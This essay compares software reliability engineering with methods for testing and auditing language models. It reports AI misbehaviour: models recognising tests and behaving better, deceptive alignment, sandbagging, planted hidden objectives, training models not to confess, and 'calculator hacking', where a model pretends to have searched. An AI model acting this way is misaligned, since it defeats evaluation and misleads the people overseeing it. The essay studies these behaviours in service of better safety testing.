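Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p* and that the tests are independent. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen no failure can exclude *p* at confidence 1 − *a* if this probability is no greater than *a*, which is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*).

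When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, and about 4.6/*p* to be 99 percent confident.

| Failure probability to exclude | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |
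| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | About 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

The last row uses hours instead of tests and assumes a constant failure rate. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* tests, instead of 3/*p*, to support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

The bound does not depend on how the system works internally, so it applies equally to a valve, an autopilot and a language model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand queries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. At a rate just below that, a billion queries would produce nearly three million failures.

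### Why testing cannot reach the aviation target

Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether experiments could show that software meets such a target. Since a software fault causes failures only on some inputs, they counted failures per input. If a program processes *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup>.

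A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails about once every ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is still 114 years, and one failure gives a very unreliable estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the tester wants no more than a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1 percent chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. The test then has to continue until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

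Extrapolation requires less testing. Programmers find a fault, repair it and test again, then use a *reliability growth model* to project further improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six versions. Assuming a slow program that handles one input a minute, they estimated from the trend that programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last fault would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

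Butler and Finelli also doubted that such a trend would continue. Experimenters can check a model only where failures are common enough to observe, and accuracy there gives little reason to trust the model at far lower failure rates. Voting among several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because no feasible test can show that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering a wider range of methods, including testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that each ran into limits as the target became stricter. Combining the methods supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. That left three choices: do without the system, use it with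 limited confidence, or accept a weaker target, at least in the system's early years. They saw the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though readers often credited them with one of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and changes as technology improves. For example, faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether each output is correct, can be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a probability of failure on demand of one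 in ten million, and the one proposed for a newer reactor needed one in a billion.

Engineers drew opposite lessons from this. Some wanted to stop assigning probabilities to design faults because they thought doing so wasted resources and encouraged self-delusion. Others argued that the aviation rules were right to certify software without demonstrating the billion-hour figure, since nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that either side would have to show that its preferred practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a claim about probability. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, takes a compromise position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

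Data from aircraft in service help, but they accumulate slowly. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a century to fly three billion hours.

### What prior evidence can add

Before engineers test a system, they have usually reviewed its design, perhaps proved parts of it correct, and seen how similar systems behaved. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities, and update it with the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret "95% confident" as a degree of belief, an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. The confidence in the zero-failure bound means only that a system with failure probability *p* would pass the test at most one time in twenty.

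Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, especially for failure rates that nobody has observed. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then works out the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults at all, and says nothing about the remaining 10 percent. The claim to be tested is that the failure probability is below *b*. In the worst case, the whole 10 percent sits just above *b*, where a program that breaks the claim is hardest to expose. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

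0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

If *b* is one in 10,000, an assessor who starts out 90 percent sure reaches 99 percent confidence after about 24,000 clean tests, compared with 46,000 under the zero-failure bound. An assessor who starts out only 50 percent sure saves almost no tests. For the aviation target, a 90 percent prior reduces the required testing from 4.6 billion hours to 2.4 billion, which is still infeasible.

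Prior evidence helps more with claims about a limited future. With the same 90 percent prior, a program that has run for a year without failing has at least a 97 percent chance of running another year without failing, and at least a 92 percent chance of running ten more, if conditions stay the same. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation in a much more general setting. A prior of this form also suits the evidence engineers have. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that work on avoiding and removing faults is evidence that a program may be perfect, but gives little direct evidence about any particular nonzero failure rate.

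A vaguer prior may not help at all. If the assessor is 90 percent sure that the failure probability is below *b*, and can say no more than that, tests without failures will never raise the guaranteed confidence in that claim. The worst-case prior puts 90 percent of the probability just below *b* and 10 percent just above it, and tests can hardly distinguish failure rates that close together.

Remaining doubt also limits how reliable a system can be claimed to be. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for treating confidence formally, and a simple calculation shows why. Someone might be 99.9 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the remaining 0.1 percent doubt proves justified, the system might fail every time. Taking both possibilities into account, the chance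 of failure on the next demand could be about one in 900, and the doubt would account for nine-tenths of it.

A prior belief that a system has no faults is little help with language models, because they already fail visibly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider arguments from a system's design generally stronger than probabilistic ones. For instance, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Nobody can yet make this kind of argument about what a trained model has learned.

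### Tests have to match use

All these calculations assume that testers draw their tests from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) therefore requires tests to be statistically representative of use.

Suppose a program always fails on one type of input, which makes up one in a million tests but one in a thousand real uses. The program has a 99 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests. If it passes, the tester would report with 95 percent confidence that it fails fewer than three times in 10,000 uses, when the true figure is ten. More tests from the same distribution would push the reported limit further below the true rate until one of them included that type of input.

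Machine-learning researchers discuss the same difficulty as *distribution shift*, though the term often refers to a difference between training data and the inputs a model meets later. The zero-failure bound requires the test inputs to match those the model meets in use, regardless of its training data. Realistic tests therefore give a valid failure rate even if the model was badly trained, but unrealistic tests may tell testers nothing about how any model will perform in use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that this may not hold, since attackers adapt their queries to a model and people find new uses for it as its abilities improve.

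### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Alignment researchers have tried to estimate probabilities too low for plain sampling to measure by using more than a count of passes and failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probability that a model would output one particular token, which is a word or part of a word. They used three small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and they selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to work.

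*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution that makes the event more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose an event happens on one input in a million. A researcher finds a distribution in which it happens one time in ten, and each input that triggers it is 100,000 times more likely than in the original distribution. Dividing one tenth by 100,000 recovers the original rate of one in a million. A thousand samples from the new distribution contain about a hundred examples of the event, instead of probably none.

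Wu and Hilton also tried methods that do not need an example of the event. In the more elaborate one, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it produced an output and split it into two uncorrelated parts. They then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. These methods and importance sampling both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The pairing method could still work when nobody can find an input that triggers the event.

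These results do not contradict the zero-failure bound. Importance sampling depends on finding failures, so if the search misses a region of dangerous inputs, the estimate will probably be too low, with nothing to warn the researcher. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input, and the estimate is then zero. The pairing method assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which they need not be, and the paper finds that this leads mainly to overestimates. Butler and Finelli had warned against a similar unproved assumption of independence between redundant programs.

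Later researchers moved to more realistic models and behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. The method alters the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead learns which benchmark questions a model tends to get wrong and concentrates sampling on them. It reports a relative standard error of about 1 percent for models that fail between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which is three to four nines of reliability rather than the five in the title. Plain sampling would need between 10 million and 100 million runs for the same precision.

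In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event using a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they first find a length that a chosen fraction of answers exceed, say one in ten. They then generate variations on the prompts that produced those longer answers, find the length that one in ten of the new answers exceed, and repeat. Six such steps would reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some cases needed only 200 evaluations.

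Eshra and colleagues used strings of random tokens as prompts, and the estimated probabilities changed considerably when they generated the strings differently. They say that the results are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. In safety engineering terms, the method lacks an operational profile.

### From a small test to a deployment

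Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict how models would behave at a much larger scale than they had tested. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if it is repeated often enough. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Measuring this is useful even when every test answer is safe, because an elicitation probability of one in a hundred is much more worrying than one in a billion.

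Their forecast has three steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* for between 100 and 1,000 queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*).
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and other extremes, gives reasons to expect a line.
3. They extend the line to find the highest score to expect among, say, 90,000 queries, and convert it back to a probability.

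To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. On average, the predicted highest probability was off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, while the simpler method's prediction was too low 72 percent of the time. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the error was a factor of about 1.5.

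A factor of 50 is a large error for most engineering purposes, but an estimate with that error can still be useful when the alternative is assuming that a clean test means no risk. Extrapolating further is harder to justify. The experiments cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation along the same line. Butler and Finelli's objection to growth models applies here too. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries will probably show no sign of it.

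Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed the mismatch between test and use more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This amounts to testing with an operational profile recorded from the previous product. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

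The forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare the two methods, the forecasts were right 92 percent of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 percent of the time. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

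The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Differences between the old and new conversations mattered less, and the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. An operational profile therefore has to include the tools a model uses and the other conditions it runs under, as well as what people type. The choice of conversations still matters, because the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

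Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their audit of real traffic might miss it. With about 700,000 replies, the limit was 2.9 in 100,000. Finding no failures in that many replies would rule out a failure rate above about 0.4 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence. Their limit is higher because they assumed auditors would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten examples, and allowed for ten different new behaviours. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would be far below either limit, and a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing one.

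### Separate reference lists

Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues do not cite Butler, Finelli, Littlewood, Strigini or any other work on software reliability. The first two papers do cite earlier research on rare failures in image recognition. The three papers share some mathematics with the older field. Williams and colleagues, for example, derive their detection limit from the binomial distribution, as Butler and Finelli did with their model of software failure. This is textbook statistics, so the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing. The alignment researchers appear to have discovered the problem independently.

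Eshra and colleagues are a partial exception. They credit their step-by-step method to a 2001 paper by Au and Beck on small failure probabilities, which comes from research on engineered structures rather than the debate about software.

Safety engineering could also borrow from AI alignment. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers had missed the chance to document how well their methods worked. Williams and colleagues settled on their predictions before looking at the results and published the failures along with the successes, which provides some of the evidence that safety engineering lacked.

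### Models that recognise a test

Reliability testing ordinarily assumes that a system responds to an input in the same way whether or not it is being tested. Language models can often detect a test from cues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results do not describe its behaviour in use, however carefully the testers chose the subject matter. Wu and Hilton give *deceptive alignment* as an especially difficult case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training.

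Test recognition can severely weaken the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of a million clean tests, only 10,000 then provide evidence about conversations that the model takes to be real, and they exclude only failure rates above three in 10,000 for those conversations. If the model recognises every test, the results place no limit on that failure rate.

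Figures OpenAI published in July 2026 are close to this extreme. GPT-5.2 could identify 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests, and it mistook 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. A model can recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it, so these figures show how badly testing could mislead but don't measure how much it actually does.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, and Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within 2.6 times those in real traffic. The method is harder to apply to agents, whose work depends on files, programs and network services that testers cannot safely let an unreleased model change. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate these tools' responses. They then showed a model one real and one simulated record and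 asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other help, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious approach, in which testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some small probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment, including whatever would convince it that the situation is real. Testers could then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution without first having to find the convincing input. They would need to define catastrophe strictly enough that a model could not meet the definition by accident. Existing methods are far from this, since Wu and Hilton tested theirs only on small models and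 single-token outputs.

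## Planting known faults to measure detection

A run of clean tests is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a serious fault. The calculations for rare failures depend on testers recognising every failure. Engineers can check this by planting faults in a program and counting how many the testers find. Alignment researchers now do much the same with language models they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

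### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed *error seeding* in the early 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits him with the idea and compares it to a wildlife census. Biologists can release a known number of marked fish into a lake, catch a sample, and use the share of marked fish to estimate how many fish live in the lake.

In the software version, someone plants *S* faults without telling the testers which ones they are. The testers find *s* of the planted faults and *n* native ones. If they find the same share of both kinds, the total number of native faults is about

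*n* × *S* / *s*.

Suppose testers find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 20 native ones. The estimated total is 20 × 50 / 40 = 25 native faults, so five remain. But if native faults are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 40 percent of them instead of 80 percent. The true total is then 50, and 30 remain. The testers cannot tell which case applies from the counts, because they are the same in both.

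Small numbers make the estimate even less certain. In a variant without planted faults, two people debug the same program separately, and the errors the first person finds take the place of the planted ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example in which each person finds 25 errors and four appear on both lists. The estimate is 156 errors, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 88 to 328. Uneven difficulty can also bias the result. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone, because both people find mostly the same easy ones, and too high if the two people search in different ways, because their lists overlap too little.

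*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a test of the method on 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how hard each error was to find by how long the program ran before it failed. Planted and native errors could both be arbitrarily hard to find, which the experimenters took as support for treating them alike. This is rather weak support, because the two kinds could cover the same range of difficulty and still contain different proportions of hard errors. The results also contradicted two other assumptions, since errors of the same type were not equally hard to find and a planted error occasionally corrected a native one.

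### Fault injection and mutation testing

Engineers also plant faults to see how the rest of a system responds. In *fault injection*, they might flip bits in memory or make a component return an error code. Natella, Winter and colleagues acknowledge in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that such experiments have exposed weaknesses in fragile systems, but say it is unclear whether the injected errors resemble the effects of real software faults. This doubt matters little to an engineer who wants to know whether a system can survive a bad value at all, but a lot to one who wants to know how often it will survive in practice.

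*Mutation testing* measures the quality of a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a missing line. The mutation score is the share of these *mutants* that the tests detect. In 1978, DeMillo and colleagues justified this method by arguing that programmers usually write nearly correct code, and that tests that catch simple mistakes will also catch more complex ones.

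In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) later checked this against 38 real faults, found through testing and use, in a European Space Agency program. Across 5,000 random sets of 100 tests, the median detection rate was 75 percent for mutants and 76 percent for real faults. In seven other programs, which contained only faults that engineers had planted by hand, the detection rate averaged 22 percentage points lower for those faults than for mutants. The engineers had tried to make the faults realistic, but they had discarded about 38 percent of their candidates as too easy to detect. The close match between mutants and real faults comes from a single program.

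In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger sample of 357 real faults in five Java programs, with 230,000 mutants. For 73 percent of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also detected at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. Of the remaining 95 faults, 32 needed a stronger or new kind of mutation, and no obvious kind would have worked for the other 63. Sets of tests that caught a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores, even when the researchers compared only code that both sets had run. Developers had already found and fixed all the real faults in the study, and faults that nobody has found may be different.

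Results also depend on the tool. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compares four tools and finds that the share of real faults their artificial faults behave like ranges from 9.76 to 76.44 percent. Faults that look alike in the code do not necessarily behave alike. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) mentions a study which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when studying methods for deciding which tests to run first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few flawed algorithms. On this evidence, mutants are reasonable for comparing two sets of tests but a poor basis for estimating how many faults remain.

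### Model organisms and auditing games

Alignment researchers use the term *model organism* for a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers know what there is to find when they have planted the behaviour themselves, whereas with naturally arising misalignment they often do not know the truth about the model and have trouble controlling for other differences.

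In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective. The techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise.

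Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

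The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changes to internal activity, meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
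| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's turn, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Access to a model's internals helped in some cases. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs on one model, compared with one of 16 by chat alone. But the most successful tools overall needed no such access. The "honesty" tool was counterproductive because it often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models that had learned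 the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 percent for those that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training.

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so these figures do not show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that AISI ran as a game with two partner organisations. A red team prepared two models that *sandbagged*, meaning that they hid some of their ability during tests, and three that did not. The red team could give any of them odd habits as decoys. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all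 three models that did not sandbag.

The blue team then spent another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, and classified two out of five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues stress that one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, cannot give a reliable detection rate.

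Alignment researchers probably reinvented the idea of planting faults to measure detection. Sheshadri and colleagues cite no work on error seeding or mutation testing, and Taylor and colleagues trace their model organisms and their game to earlier alignment papers.

### Whether planted misalignment is realistic

Two groups that build model organisms disagree about whether planted faults are easier or harder to detect than faults that arise naturally, though each could be right about its own models. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than models whose misbehaviour emerged "more diffusely", because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. Their red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, which could therefore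 underperform without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt and resist detection.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Then they applied four tools for reading a model's internal activity.

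The training method greatly affected how easily the tools revealed a quirk, but mostly without a consistent pattern across quirks and tools. One exception was that quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers used a more realistic method, working the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Quirks were also generally much harder to detect in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is "substantial doubt" about using current model organisms to judge such tools. Their results suggest that natural misalignment may be harder to find than the usual planted kind, though even their most realistic quirks were planted.

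Careless planting can also make a behaviour artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that 80 models from an existing collection reached only 85.7 percent of the original model's score on a conversation test. One model would answer "yes" or "no" when asked to explain its decision, which gives an auditor little information. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one tool revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). This result covers only one tool and small models, but it shows why auditors should check a model organism for side effects. All 11 earlier works that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

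Software researchers have found a similar benefit from planting faults early. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two ways of planting faults in neural networks. Some tools alter the data or code before training, for example by mislabelling examples, while others alter the trained network. Faults planted before training resembled real ones more closely, in that the same test inputs tended to expose both. But they take longer to create, because each requires training the network again. In one earlier comparison, altering the trained network was about 61 times as fast.

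Ahmed and colleagues could measure how realistic planted bugs were because they had collections of real bugs for comparison. The auditing studies have no comparable collection of naturally occurring misalignment, so their success rates apply only to planted behaviour.

### What each field could borrow

Alignment researchers could assemble such a set from misbehaviour that arose in training without being planted and that developers later confirmed. Two candidates are the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in its conversation data and Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in AISI's tests. Auditors who did not know about these cases could try to find them. If the tools that do best on planted behaviour also did best on this set, benchmarks such as AuditBench would be more credible. As with the Java faults, the set would contain only problems that someone had already found.

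They could also use detection rates to decide how much a clean audit is worth. The seeding formula is no help here, because it gives an estimate of zero whenever auditors find no native faults. Suppose instead that a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors never accuse an innocent model. If they would find a real objective with probability *d*, the chance that the model has one after a clean audit is

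0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9).

With AuditBench's best tool (*d* = 0.58), the chance falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. With the average result for its hardest models (*d* = 0.222), the chance falls only to 8 percent. If natural misalignment is half as easy to find as the misalignment in those models, it falls only to 9 percent. A developer who relied on the best result could therefore underestimate the remaining risk by half.

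Safety engineers could borrow the use of red teams and decoys from AI alignment. A mutation tool makes its changes mechanically and does not try to hide them. This is adequate for measuring how well honest mistakes are detected, but not for judging whether reviewers would notice malicious code from a supplier. A red team could hide such code in some programs, put strange but harmless code in others, and count the attacks that reviewers miss and the harmless programs they reject.

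## Redundant protections and shared failures

The investigator missed the planted behaviour 42 percent of the time with AuditBench's best tool. Adding a second investigator with the same miss rate would lower this to about 18 percent (0.42 × 0.42) if their misses were independent, but wouldn't lower it at all if both always missed the same cases. Engineers face the same uncertainty when they protect a system with several imperfect layers, a practice they call *defence in depth*. They worry about *common-cause failures*, in which several protections fail for the same reason.

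*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation sequence. The accident had defeated three of its four safety mechanisms, because the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

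### N-version programming

Redundancy works well against parts that wear out, because two pumps rarely break at the same time, but it doesn't protect against a software fault if the spare computer runs a copy of the same program. In the late 1970s, Chen and Avižienis (later a co-author of the dependability taxonomy) proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Several teams independently write programs from the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. This is a form of *design diversity*, which means building redundant components differently so that they do not share faults.

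Suppose each program fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent. A vote among three programs goes wrong when at least two fail, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, the vote goes wrong on about three in a million. Some enthusiasts concluded that each program could be of ordinary quality, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

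Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), noted that multi-version programming was already in use. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control trains around Gothenburg. Researchers had found faults common to several versions in earlier experiments, but nobody had designed an experiment to test whether the versions failed independently.

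### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for every program might have filtered out faults they shared.

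They ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent.

Knight and Leveson then calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent. If program *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that none fails is the product of the (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) terms. The chance of a coincident failure is one minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one program fails. The measured failure rates imply about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Two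 programs failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343 and four on 242. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several with others. Unshared faults tended to be ordinary slips, such as typing *i* for *j* in an array index.

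Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and said that N-version programming might still work with enough versions. But they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degree courses.

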